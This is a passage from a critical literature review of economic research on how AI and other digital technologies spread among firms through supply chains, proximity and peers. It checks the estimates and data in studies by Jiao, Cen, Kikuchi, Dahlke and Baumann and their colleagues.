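Jiao and colleagues also find that buyers' later sales rise with their suppliers' AI staff. They describe the pattern as consistent with full mediation, which would mean that papers raise sales only through suppliers. But they estimate that the route through suppliers accounts for just 7.1% of the total effect (matching the other 7.1% by coincidence), so about 93% comes from something else.

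They concede that without a clean natural experiment they can't rule out every other cause, and that data like theirs can't definitively separate coordination from the spread of knowledge. They still claim that the evidence as a whole favours coordination. The evidence fits that explanation, but it would fit about as well if a buyer had changed both its strategy and its suppliers in the same few years.

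### Close contact or new relationships

| | Cen and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2009–2019 | 2014–2019 |
| Buyer's move into AI | Hires AI staff | Publishes AI research |
| Suppliers' response | AI hiring within each buyer-supplier pair | Average AI staff at all recorded suppliers |
| Does buyers' AI hiring predict suppliers'? | Yes | Not clearly |
| Where the effect is stronger | Short distances; managers who moved from the buyer | Industries with newer relationships and longer supply chains |
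| Explanation | Learning through contact | Reassurance through publication |

The studies seem to disagree about whether a close relationship helps. Jiao and colleagues found a sizeable effect only where relationships were short (an estimate of 0.305, against 0.058 where they were long), whereas long-standing partners should respond most if suppliers learn through contact. Jiao and colleagues reason that firms that have dealt with each other for years don't need a published paper to know each other's plans.

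Both findings could be right, because a supplier can be close to the buyer without having traded with it for long. The two studies also start from different acts by the buyer. A manager who changes jobs takes know-how to one supplier, while all suppliers can read a paper, so papers should matter most where such private contact is missing.

I wouldn't put much weight on the contrast, though. Jiao and colleagues divided their sample by the average length of relationships in each industry, not by the age of each relationship, so they didn't test whether a new supplier responds more than an old one. The gap between the two groups is also only marginally significant. Industries with short relationships replace suppliers more often, so a changing list of suppliers would distort their average most. The larger effect in those industries may come from buyers taking on new suppliers that already had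 AI staff, rather than from existing suppliers hiring AI staff.

The disagreement over buyers' own AI staff is harder to reconcile. Cen and colleagues' central finding is that AI hiring spreads from buyers to suppliers. In Jiao and colleagues' fullest regression, the estimate for this effect is 0.061, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. Jiao and colleagues average over every recorded supplier, which might hide an effect confined to suppliers that depend heavily on the buyer, the group Cen and colleagues studied. But heavy dependence also gives the buyer bargaining power, so this explanation would make catering look more important than Cen and colleagues think.

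### How many American firms use AI in 2026

Both studies end in 2019, when most firms employed no AI specialists. Far more firms use AI now, but estimates range from about 6% to more than half:

| Source | Period | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm uses AI in at least one business function | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% of firms |
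| Ramp AI Index | September 2026 | The firm pays for an AI product or service | Over 50% of businesses covered |
| S&P 500 study | 2025 | AI carries out tasks within the firm's business processes | 5.7% of S&P 500 firms |

The official figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a nationally representative survey. These figures include firms of every size, and most American firms are small. Weighting firms by employment raises the 18% to 32% and the 23% to 41%. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. The firms surveyed expected the overall rate to reach 22% within six months.

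Some firms don't count as AI adopters even though their workers use AI. An accountant, for example, can draft letters with a chatbot before the firm has any policy on AI. A firm can also count as an adopter when only one department uses AI.

The Ramp AI Index is based on company spending records, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes its limits. The index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the adoption rate it reports. But it covers businesses that use Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software, and these may well be quicker than most to pay for new software. Its data are also at least eight months later than the Census survey's, and adoption has been rising throughout.

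*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses the strictest definition. It counts only "deep" adoption, in which AI performs tasks as part of a business process, such as managing a retailer's supply chain. It excludes employees' use of standalone chatbots. By this measure, adoption among these large companies rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

The findings of a study of trading partners could depend on which definition it uses. Suppose a carmaker starts using AI to schedule production, and a year later the office staff at its parts maker start using a chatbot. AI would have spread to the supplier according to the Census Bureau's count of worker use, but not according to the S&P 500 definition or a count of AI specialists.

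### Why the 2010s may be a poor guide

In the 2010s, a firm that wanted AI usually needed people who could train a model on its own data, and Babina and colleagues describe the shortage of such people as one of the most important constraints on adoption. That made a manager from an advanced buyer valuable to a supplier. Since ChatGPT's public launch in late 2022, a parts maker has been able to start with a subscription and no specialist. FRED Blog figures show a jump in adoption after the launch. Counts of AI staff are therefore a much worse measure of adoption than they were, and a supplier is less likely to start using AI because it hired someone from a buyer.

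Jiao and colleagues' mechanism may also have weakened. A supplier needs reassurance before it spends heavily on a system tailored to one buyer, but very little before it takes out a monthly subscription that it can cancel and that works equally well for its other buyers.

The launch was also a huge common shock, because every firm in the country could try the same tool in the same month. Current uses of AI also give buyers and suppliers less reason to copy each other. Bonney and colleagues found that adopters most often use AI in sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). For example, a carmaker that writes its advertisements with AI gains nothing if its brake supplier does the same.

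The older evidence probably applies best to deep adoption of AI. A firm that wants AI to inspect parts or plan deliveries still has to connect it to its own data, retrain staff and decide what to do when the system is wrong. A trading partner that has already done this can help. A supplier whose forecasts depend on its buyer's production plans also still has reason to care whether the buyer will keep sharing them. But few firms have yet adopted AI this deeply, even in the S&P 500.

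## Six digital technologies in 500 firms

In *Dual-Channel Technology Diffusion*, Tatsuru Kikuchi, an economist at the University of Tokyo, set out to measure both how far a technology spreads through nearby firms and how far it spreads through trading partners. Most studies of supply chains hold location constant. Kikuchi's study covers 500 firms from 2010 to 2023 and six technologies: cloud computing, AI, big-data analytics, the internet of things (machines and sensors that send data over a network), blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions) and generative AI.

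Kikuchi concludes that both channels operate "at full strength". The results don't support this for supply links, because Kikuchi calculated the supply-network measure partly from adoption, the outcome that measure was supposed to explain.

### How adoption falls with distance

For each firm without a technology, Kikuchi found the nearest firm that had adopted it by the previous year. The model assumes that the chance of adopting falls by the same proportion with every extra kilometre:

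$$P(d) = P_0\,e^{-\kappa d}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest adopter in kilometres and $P_0$ is the chance of adoption for a firm right next to one. The estimated decay rate $\kappa$ averages 0.0435 per kilometre across the six technologies, so the effect falls by half at 16 kilometres and by 95% at 69 kilometres. If a parts maker next door to an adopter has a 20% chance of adopting, one 16 kilometres away has a 10% chance and one 69 kilometres away has a 1% chance. The 69-kilometre distance, which Kikuchi calls the spatial boundary, depends on the choice of 95% as the cutoff, and a 99% cutoff would put the boundary at 106 kilometres.

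Kikuchi derives this curve from the physics of diffusion, in which heat flows from warm places to cold ones. Diffusion produces exponential decay only when there is also a steady loss, as when a heated plate leaks warmth into the air. Kikuchi adds such a loss without explaining what it means for a firm's technology. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the physics behind it.

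The estimates are very similar. The boundary is 71 kilometres for AI and 68 for generative AI, and it stays within about 2 kilometres of 69 throughout the 14 years. By contrast, *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* found that the effect of distance between countries fades over time. Cloud computing is delivered over the internet, while sensors have to be installed on site, so it is odd that both depend on distance in the same way.

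The model also fits remarkably well, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for) above 0.99 for every technology. No model of distance could predict individual yes-or-no decisions that well. If half of all firms were near an adopter and had a 50% chance of adopting, and the other half were far away and had a 10% chance, distance would account for only 19% of the variation, because chance would still decide most individual cases. An R-squared of 0.99 is plausible only for averages, such as the adoption rate among all firms 10 to 20 kilometres from an adopter, and Kikuchi doesn't describe any such grouping. The paper's own table reports a correlation of −0.68 between adoption and distance, which corresponds to an R-squared of 0.46.

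Even a real decline with distance could have other causes. A firm in a big city is likely to be close to an adopter because it is close to many firms. It also has more consultants and engineers nearby, so it might adopt early whatever its neighbours did. Kikuchi controls for firms' size, age and industry, but not for how many firms are nearby.

Kikuchi also uses the curve to value subsidies. A $100,000 subsidy supposedly brings neighbouring firms another $40,000 in benefits, if 500 firms are spread evenly over 25,000 square kilometres. This calculation treats the number of firms per square kilometre, 0.02, as the number per kilometre of distance. But firms at a given distance lie on a ring around the subsidised firm, and the ring gets longer as the distance grows. The correct sum is

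$$\int_0^{69} e^{-0.0435d} \times 0.02 \times 2\pi d \;\mathrm{d}d \approx 53,$$

which would make the neighbours' benefits about $5.3 million. That is absurd for a $100,000 subsidy. The formula assumes that a firm next door gains as much as the firm that gets the money, and the unit error hid how unrealistic this was.

### Algebraic connectivity

For supply links, Kikuchi uses algebraic connectivity, which measures how firmly a network holds together. The Czech mathematician Miroslav Fiedler introduced it in 1973. The measure is zero if the network is in two separate pieces, and low if only a few weak links join one half to the other.

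Take a foundry that sells to a parts maker, which sells to a carmaker, and give both links the same weight $w$. Now assign each firm a number $x$. For each link, square the difference between the two firms' numbers and multiply by the weight. Then add up the results:

$$Q = \sum_{\text{links}} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

$Q$ is zero if all the firms have the same number. Algebraic connectivity, $\lambda_2$, is the smallest possible $Q$ when the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to one, which forces them to differ. In the three-firm line, $Q$ is smallest with the foundry at $1/\sqrt{2}$, the parts maker at 0 and the carmaker at $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Each link then contributes $w/2$, so $\lambda_2 = w$.

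For 500 firms, a computer gets the same answer from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each firm's total link weight goes on the diagonal, and the weight of each link, with a minus sign, goes where the two firms' row and column meet:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} w & -w & 0 \\ -w & 2w & -w \\ 0 & -w & w \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying certain patterns of numbers by this matrix changes only their scale. The scaling factors are the matrix's eigenvalues, here $0$, $w$ and $3w$. The smallest is always zero, because it belongs to the pattern in which all firms have the same value. The second smallest is the algebraic connectivity.

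$\lambda_2$ matters for diffusion if each firm's use of a technology moves towards that of its partners at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Differences between firms then shrink roughly as $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$, so they disappear faster in a network with a higher $\lambda_2$. Kikuchi calls $1/\lambda_2$ the mixing time.

In Kikuchi's equation, technology spreads through trading links the way heat spreads. When a hot plate warms a cold one, the hot plate cools down and the average temperature stays the same. The links likewise leave average adoption unchanged. But a carmaker that teaches its supplier to use AI doesn't forget how to use it. If 12% of firms had AI in 2010, the links in the equation would eventually give every firm a 12% level of adoption, and the actual rise to 76% would have to come entirely from a separate term for outside forces such as policies and shocks.

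Kikuchi reports that $\lambda_2$ for AI rose 380%, from 4.68 in 2010 to 22.48 in 2023. It rose 346% to 364% for four of the other technologies and 175% for cloud computing. In the subsidy calculation, Kikuchi treats the mixing time as a number of years. In those units, differences in AI adoption between firms should have largely faded within months in 2010 and within weeks in 2023. But adoption took 13 years to rise from 12% to 76%.

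### A network measure that contains the outcome

$\lambda_2$ rose because Kikuchi gives a link more weight when the firms it joins have adopted the technology. A link counts in full if both firms have adopted it, half if one has, and a tenth if neither has. The average number of partners hardly changed, and the share of possible links that existed fell from 5.9% to 5.8%, so the rise doesn't mean that firms became better connected.

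Suppose a price cut leads the three firms in the line to adopt AI one after another, each for its own reasons. None of them influences the others, but the connectivity still rises tenfold:

| Firms that have adopted | Foundry–parts maker link | Parts maker–carmaker link | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Carmaker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Carmaker and parts maker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
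| All three | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Kikuchi reports an average correlation of 0.955 between adoption and connectivity and takes it as evidence that supply chains actively shape diffusion. But across the four rows of this example, the number of adopters and connectivity have a correlation of 0.96 with no influence.

A rough calculation shows how much of the reported rise could come from the weights alone. Suppose a share $p$ of firms have adopted and they are scattered at random over the network. Both firms on a link have then adopted with probability $p^2$, exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, and neither with probability $(1-p)^2$. The average weight of a link is

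$$p^2 + 0.5 \times 2p(1-p) + 0.1(1-p)^2 = p + 0.1(1-p)^2.$$

If every link's weight grew by the same proportion, $\lambda_2$ would grow by that proportion too. The table compares growth in the average weight with the growth in $\lambda_2$ that Kikuchi reports.

| Technology | Adoption, 2010 | Adoption, 2023 | Growth in average weight | Reported growth in connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 27% | 93% | 188% | 175% |
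| Big-data analytics | 18% | 88% | 257% | 352% |
| Internet of things | 15% | 82% | 270% | 364% |
| AI | 12% | 76% | 288% | 380% |
| Blockchain | 5% | 70% | 406% | 364% |
| Generative AI | 0% | 53% | 452% | 346% |
| Average | | | 310% | 330% |

This is only an approximation, because connectivity depends most on the weakest part of a network and real adopters aren't scattered at random. Kikuchi's formula also multiplies each link by the value of trade, which rose by 80% on average and would raise $\lambda_2$ even if nobody adopted anything. The approximation doesn't capture the differences between technologies, but it shows that the weights alone can produce a rise of about the reported size.

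Kikuchi presents the high correlation as a check that the weighting works as intended, since more adoption "activates" more links. But Kikuchi also treats the rise in connectivity as a finding about diffusion, in which adoption tightens the network and the tighter network speeds up adoption. The first effect is true by construction, and the paper never tests the second. When Kikuchi counted links with one adopter as 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5, connectivity for AI still rose by 376% and 386%. These checks don't remove the circularity, because the measure includes adoption with every weight.

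Kikuchi also recalculated $\lambda_2$ with every link counted in full, whether or not the firms had adopted, which removes adoption from the measure. This check could have helped, but the reported results, 7.93 in 2010 and 21.77 in 2023, are identical to those for cloud computing in the main analysis. The 2023 figure is also inconsistent with the AI result. Counting every link in full can only increase the terms in $Q$, so it can't lower $\lambda_2$, yet 21.77 is below the 22.48 that Kikuchi reports for AI with the reduced weights.

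Other values don't fit the described method either. Five of the technologies have the same connectivity in 2010, 4.68, although their adoption ranged from 0% for generative AI to 18% for big-data analytics. The average link weight would have been about 0.10 for generative AI and 0.25 for big-data analytics. In 2023, generative AI's connectivity is only 4% below cloud computing's, although adoption was 53% for generative AI and 93% for cloud computing.

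The paper's advice to subsidise well-connected firms rests on a similar number. Kikuchi states that one subsidised adoption indirectly affects 10.8 other firms, and attributes this to the mixing time without showing the derivation. The figure is half the average connectivity in 2023 (21.61). If it comes from there, it reflects how many firms had already adopted rather than how many would adopt after a subsidised firm did.

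### Distance against supply links

Kikuchi compared how well each channel accounts for adoption. The averages across the six technologies are:

| Variables in the model | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest adopter | 0.9916 |
| Number of partners and algebraic connectivity | 0.2041 |
| Both | 0.9951 |

Adding the network variables to distance raises R-squared by 0.0035. Kikuchi had predicted that a model with both channels would perform substantially better, and responds that distance left almost nothing to explain. This defence is partly reasonable, because 0.0035 is about 40% of the variation that distance left unexplained. But if these R-squared values describe averages, that unexplained variation is mostly small irregularities in a smooth curve, and almost any variable that rises over time could explain some of them.

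The larger problem is that neither network variable measures whether a firm's own partners have adopted. A parts maker with 29 partners has the same partner count whether all of them use AI or none do. Connectivity is a single number for the whole network in each year, so it can't explain why one firm adopted in 2014 and another in 2021. Kikuchi's combined regression also has a separate constant for each year. Within one technology, that constant completely absorbs connectivity, so the regression can't estimate connectivity's effect. The paper therefore never tests whether technologies pass between partners, although a dataset with adoption dates and supply links would allow it.

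The same goes for the claim that the two channels work independently. Kikuchi bases it partly on a correlation of −0.11 between the strength of distance decay and the strength of network growth across technologies. With only six technologies, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.77. The paper also reports a correlation of only −0.08 between a firm's distance to the nearest adopter and its number of partners. But the channels could still overlap, because most of a firm's partners can be nearby however many it has.

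Kikuchi's later papers move away from treating nearness and business links as independent. Kikuchi (2025), in *Beyond Borders*, studied how minimum wages affect pay in other American counties and attributed 40% of the spread to a mixed effect of nearness and industry links. Kikuchi (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*, starts by observing that banks do a disproportionate share of their business with banks nearby. If parts makers do the same, a regression that includes distance but not partners' adoption will attribute some of the partners' influence to location.

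### The pandemic test

Kikuchi also used the arrival of Covid-19 in 2020 to test how inaccurate ordinary methods are when firms affect each other. The test compares 2017–2019 with 2020–2023 for five technologies, excluding generative AI, which was too new. The ordinary estimate is that the pandemic raised adoption by an average of 9.57 percentage points, but adjusting for distance to the nearest adopter reduces this to 3.72 points.

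As in Estonia, the pandemic left no unaffected firms for comparison. Kikuchi refers to treated and control firms but never defines them, and the treatment variable in the regression only marks the years from 2020 onwards. The regression also has a separate constant for each year, which absorbs that variable completely, so the equation as written can't estimate the pandemic's effect.

Kikuchi found effects near zero for false pandemic dates in 2015 and 2017, even though adoption was already climbing fast. AI adoption, for example, rose from 28% in 2015 to 63% in 2020. The estimates therefore can't be simple differences between the two periods and must come from some other comparison. Nobody can interpret the 9.57 points without knowing which firms Kikuchi compared with which.

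Chau (2023), in *An empirical and theoretical approach to Network Effects in Technology Diffusion*, had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison, so Chau first sorted American oil and gas areas by how strongly networked they were. New information about fracking reached all of these areas, and Chau found that firms in the highly networked ones responded more. Kikuchi could have sorted firms in a similar way by their partners' adoption in 2019.

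The paper's main result from this test is that ordinary methods have a 61% bias. That figure is the drop from 9.57 to 3.72 as a share of the larger number. Kikuchi describes it as an overestimate relative to the adjusted figure, but by that standard 9.57 is 157% too high. Either percentage measures bias only if 3.72 is the true effect, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. If the pandemic led many firms to adopt in 2020, the remaining firms were closer to their nearest adopter from 2021. Holding that distance constant would then remove part of the pandemic's effect along with any bias.

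The average also hides large differences between technologies. The ordinary estimate is 22.6 points for blockchain, 2.6 for AI and 1.5 for cloud computing, and the last two are not clearly different from zero.

Kikuchi's third version adjusts for the network by dividing adoption by the growth in $\lambda_2$ since 2019, and the average effect becomes −0.74 points. But $\lambda_2$ grows because firms adopt, so this adjustment cancels out the change it is meant to measure. Suppose adoption rises from 50% to 60% while $\lambda_2$ rises by 24.5%, the average increase Kikuchi reports after the pandemic began. Dividing 60 by 1.245 gives 48%, which turns a rise of 10 points into a fall of 2 points.

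Kikuchi interprets the 24.5% increase as a lasting change in how technology spreads through supply networks, because it hadn't reversed by 2023. But it could hardly have reversed, since a firm in these data counts as an adopter in every year after it first adopts, and so the weights based on adoption can never fall.

Any common shock would have the same effect on the measure. For example, small Japanese firms started using generative AI in bursts after the release of new models, according to RIETI's *How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies*. If their supply network were weighted in Kikuchi's way, it would appear to tighten after each release, even if none of them had discussed AI with a trading partner.

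Kikuchi also cites a 26.9% rise in connectivity among European banks after Covid-19 as support. *Network Contagion Dynamics in European Banking* (Kikuchi, 2025), the paper cited for this figure, instead reports that connectivity fell by 45% between 2018 and 2023. The 26.9% comes from a different paper by Kikuchi on the same industry. In the technology study, higher connectivity also means that things spread more easily, whereas in the cited paper's formula, financial distress dies out over a shorter distance when connectivity is higher.

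### The data

The paper gives no source for its adoption records, supply links or firm locations. It counts a technology as adopted only when a firm actively uses it in its operations, not just in a trial, but doesn't explain how anyone established this for 500 firms and six technologies in every year since 2010. No observation is missing and no firm leaves the sample, which is rare over 14 years because firms merge and fail. Two of Kikuchi's other papers do name their sources. The European banking paper uses published stress-test data, and the 2026 paper uses bank exposures from the Bank for International Settlements.

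Several of the published figures contradict each other:

- The text puts generative AI at 69% adoption in 2023, the highest of the six technologies. The table puts it at 53%, the lowest. Cloud computing is at 55% in the text and 93% in the table.
- The greatest distance between any two firms is supposedly 892 kilometres. But the firms' longitudes run from that of San Francisco to that of Boston, and at the latitudes given, two firms that far apart must be at least 3,900 kilometres from each other.
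- The smallest firm has revenue of $28 million, but no firm trades less than $980 million with the others in the sample.
- The distance analysis has 3,500 observations for every technology. An analysis of firms that haven't yet adopted should have far fewer for cloud computing, which 58% of firms had by 2015, than for blockchain, which 17% had.

Some of these may be writing errors. The problem with the distances is more serious because the decay rate depends directly on them. If the firms are spread across the United States, the 69-kilometre boundary needs recalculating; otherwise, the coordinates belong to some other set of firms. Until Kikuchi identifies the data, the numbers are better read as an illustration of a method than as evidence about American companies.

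### What a sound test would need

The study's reasoning is better than its execution. Trading partners are often neighbours, so it makes sense to measure the influence of neighbours and trading partners together. Kikuchi is also right that adoption can affect the comparison firms. Supply links are a sensible place to look for influence between firms that are too far apart to visit each other's plants.

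A sound version would replace connectivity with each firm's exposure to adopting partners the year before. Exposure also uses adoption data, but only the partners' earlier adoption, not the firm's own. The links should date from before the technology arrived, like the 1967 production network that Carvalho and Voigtländer used. Kikuchi regards the supply links as stable because 85% survive from one year to the next. But at that rate, only 44% would last five years and 12% would last from 2010 to 2023. A study that updated the links every year would therefore mix partners' influence with firms' choice of new partners.

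The effects of trade and proximity are easiest to separate when a firm's trading partners are not its neighbours. For example, a parts maker might trade with adopters 400 kilometres away and be next door to a printing works that has adopted but doesn't trade with it. A regression that includes exposure to both adopting partners and adopting neighbours could compare the two effects in percentage points, which would be more informative than comparing R-squared values. It would still need placebo partners, and preferably something outside the firms' control that led some partners to adopt.

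Kikuchi's 2026 paper follows 17 of the world's largest banks as they joined SWIFT gpi, a faster system for international payments launched in 2017. It measures each bank's network position using geography and financial exposures instead of adoption. Better-connected banks joined earlier, by about 16 days for each unit of the measure. After Kikuchi controlled for total assets, the estimate fell to about 8 days and could have been zero. With only 17 banks, the study can't rule out bank size as the explanation.

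Algebraic connectivity could still be useful if researchers calculated it from trade alone, before a technology appeared, for many separate networks, such as the supply chains of different industries or countries. They could then test whether the technology later spread faster in the better-connected networks. A single network of 500 firms gives only one value, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

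## AI adoption among peers and neighbours in Europe

A parts maker that starts using AI may be following the carmaker it supplies, a rival parts maker or a neighbouring firm. Its peers, meaning firms of similar size in the same industry, are mostly competitors, not trading partners. A study that ignores peers and neighbours will attribute some of their influence to the carmaker.

### Finding AI adopters from their websites

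Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, collected the websites of 1.14 million firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2022. They searched the sites for AI terms and found about 248,000 paragraphs, then sorted 3,000 by hand and used these to train a language model to sort the rest. A paragraph about AI in the firm's own products, services, processes or jobs counted as "deep" knowledge, while a news item or blog post about AI counted as superficial. A firm with at least one deep paragraph counted as an adopter.

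By this measure, only 1.5% of firms had adopted AI, while surveys put the share at around 10% in several European countries. Dahlke and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best for firms that develop AI, because these advertise it prominently. A parts maker that uses AI to check its castings has little reason to advertise it. The method can also count firms that don't use AI as adopters. One of the published examples of deep knowledge is an advertisement that promises apprentices they will work on future topics such as robotics or AI.

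The websites date from before the recent boom. Garbers and Gregory (2026) found in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* that the share of European firms active in AI rose from 1% in 2016 to 12% in 2024, with faster growth after 2022. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that about 70% of euro-area firms reported some use of AI by the end of 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. The website study therefore describes a small group of early adopters, many of which probably sell AI.

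### Industry, district and web links

About 381,000 of the firms had a link to or from another firm's website in the sample. For these, Dahlke and colleagues tested three kinds of exposure:

- the share of other firms in the same district, and in the same narrow industry, that had adopted AI
- the share of the firm's web links that connected it to adopters, with two-way links measured separately
- the firm's number of links within the "AI knowledge network", which consists of firms with any AI content and the firms linked to them

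All three measures predicted adoption among firms of similar size, age and innovativeness. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of adoption rises when a measure goes from its lowest possible value to its highest, and when it rises by one standard deviation. The last column is approximate because the published standard deviations are rounded and most were calculated across all 1.14 million firms.

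| Exposure | Lowest to highest value | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters in the same district | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| Adopters in the same industry | 20.0 | 0.6 |
| Share of links to adopters | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of two-way links to adopters | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| Links within the AI knowledge network | 25.9 | 0.5 |

Dahlke and colleagues conclude that pressure from a firm's surroundings matters more than its direct links. The first column supports this, but the changes it describes don't occur in practice, since firms with AI content made up at most about 6% of any district. In the second column, a firm's industry still matters about twice as much as its direct links, but its district matters no more than those links.

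None of these figures shows that one firm influenced another. The data all come from a single point in time, and the share of adopters in an industry also reflects how useful AI is there. Two software firms, for example, may both have adopted AI because it suits software. Dahlke and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as correlations.

Firms linked to AI adopters were more likely to adopt AI themselves, especially when the linked firms' websites were similar. Learning could explain this, because firms can more easily use the methods of similar firms, but so could sorting. The distance between linked firms made no clear difference to the strength of the association, whereas Cen and colleagues found a stronger connection between American buyers and suppliers that were close together.

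Dahlke and colleagues also ran a small test over time, which they call crude, using two rounds of a Swiss survey with 790 firms. Firms that already used AI in the first round were about 11 percentage points more likely to use it in the second for each link they had to an adopter. Among firms that did not yet use AI, the difference was 3.5 points and not clearly distinguishable from zero. If anything, the links were associated with keeping AI rather than starting to use it.

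### A closed group of adopters

Only 4% of all firms had a web link to a firm with AI content. The adopters were closely linked to each other but weren't central in the wider network, where their knowledge could easily have reached other firms. Among firms with similar links within the AI knowledge network, those with shorter paths to all other firms were slightly less likely to adopt AI. Dahlke and colleagues describe a rather closed system of adopters and suggest that it may explain why AI was spreading slowly.

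In Estonia's trade records, by contrast, the most central firms were also the most digital. Both results can be true, since a large wholesaler may have thousands of buyers and good digital systems without ever linking its website to an AI company. The closed group may also have formed without firms influencing each other. Firms that develop AI would have good reason to link to one another even if none had learned about AI from the others.

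The largest figure in the table, for links within the AI knowledge network, has a more basic problem because the measure contains part of the outcome, much like Kikuchi's measure of connectivity. As Dahlke and colleagues describe it, the network includes every link of a firm that has AI content, but a firm without AI content enters only if it has a link to one that does. If a firm has ten links, none of them to a firm with AI content, adding a paragraph about AI to its own website raises its count from zero to ten. The share of links to adopters doesn't have this flaw, because it depends only on the other firms' websites.

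### Web links and trade links

A web link from one firm to another shows that someone at the first firm thought the second worth linking to. The second firm may be a buyer, a supplier, a research partner or the agency that built the website. The link's direction doesn't show which firm is the buyer, because a parts maker may list the carmakers it supplies and a carmaker may list its suppliers. A link also doesn't show how much the firms trade or whether they still do. The average firm had fewer than five links, so the links probably miss most trading relationships. Dahlke and colleagues leave it to future research to identify the buyers and suppliers among the linked firms.

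Links to adopters can also include simple purchases of AI. One example of deep knowledge is an organisation's statement that a partner company is helping it use AI to improve weather forecasts. If the statement links to the partner's website, the same sentence identifies the organisation as an adopter and connects it to a firm with AI knowledge. The partner may well be a supplier, but it may have sold AI without using it in its own operations. Turkish customs records raise the same problem when a factory buys its robots from an integrator.

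Two-way links are better evidence of a working relationship because both firms have to acknowledge it. But they are too rare to account for much of the difference between adopters and other firms.

### How slowly jobs leave the places where a technology began

Kikuchi's estimate that local influence fades within 69 kilometres is based on data of unknown origin. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to how much location matters. It identifies phrases for new technologies in patents, job advertisements and companies' earnings calls, and tracks where in the United States the related jobs appeared.

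Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. As a technology matured, hiring spread to other regions, but full dispersal took around 50 years. VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, a column on an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers compared regional concentration with the number of years since each technology's commercial breakthrough. The 50-year figure is therefore typical across many technologies, and AI may spread faster or more slowly.

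The first jobs in a technology mostly went to highly skilled people. Later jobs required less skill on average, but the high-skill jobs spread most slowly and stayed concentrated in the pioneering places for decades. Studies that measure AI adoption by the number of specialists a firm employs, as Cen and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues did, therefore count the jobs most tied to location. A chip designer in Silicon Valley and its nearby supplier could both hire AI specialists years before similar pairs in Ohio did, even if neither influenced the other. To rule this out, a study needs region-by-year effects or placebo partners from the same region.

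### An experiment on peers' investment

The European Central Bank and the European Commission regularly survey firms about their access to finance. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues used this survey for an experiment on AI, which they describe in *Innovation without borders?* They analysed the answers of senior managers at 3,316 firms in 12 euro-area countries.

The managers first guessed what share of firms in their own country, sector and size class had invested in AI by June 2025. They then guessed the share for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers told a random half of the managers the actual shares, which came from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, all the managers said what shares of these firms they expected to invest in AI in the next 12 months, and what percentage of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

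Most of the first guesses were too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic peers and 7 for foreign ones. Managers who heard the actual figures raised their expectations of both groups. They also planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3% among managers who heard nothing.

This difference is evidence of cause because chance alone decided which firms heard the figures. Ordinarily, managers who think that many competitors use AI may also plan to use it themselves because it is useful in their industry or because they are keen on technology. Random selection made industry, enthusiasm and local conditions the same on average in both halves of the sample. A common shock, such as a cheaper AI tool, would also have affected both halves equally. Before the interviewers gave out any information, 69% of firms in one half and 70% in the other used AI.

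Some of the figures were unreliable. For example, interviewers told large Finnish construction firms that 75% of their peers had invested, a figure based on eight answers. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which tests what managers plan when they believe that their peers are investing more, whether or not the belief is correct.

### Domestic and foreign peers

Informed managers heard both figures at once, so simply comparing them with uninformed managers can't separate the effects of the two figures. But managers had made different mistakes in their initial guesses. One who had guessed far too low for domestic peers and correctly for foreign ones was surprised only by the domestic figure. Baumann and colleagues compared informed and uninformed firms with the same initial mistakes to see how much each kind of surprise changed expectations and plans.

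Let $\theta_d$ be the effect on a firm's planned AI share of expecting one more percentage point of domestic peers to invest, and $\theta_f$ the same for foreign peers. The estimates fit together as follows:

$$0.140 = 0.259\,\theta_d + 0.036\,\theta_f$$

$$-0.009 = 0.154\,\theta_d + 0.434\,\theta_f$$

In the first line, a domestic surprise of one point raised the planned AI share by 0.140 points, expectations of domestic peers by 0.259 points and expectations of foreign peers by 0.036 points. The second line gives the same three changes for a foreign surprise. The solution is $\theta_d = 0.57$ and $\theta_f = -0.22$. If a manager expects 10 percentage points more domestic peers to invest, the firm plans to put another 5.7% of its investment budget into AI.

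A foreign surprise of 10 points left firms' plans almost unchanged. But it also raised their expectations of domestic peers by 1.5 points, which should have raised plans by about 0.9 points. The estimated effect of foreign peers is negative because it accounts for this missing rise, not because firms cut their plans when they heard about foreign investment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.09, so the true effect could be zero or moderately negative, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the effect of domestic peers.

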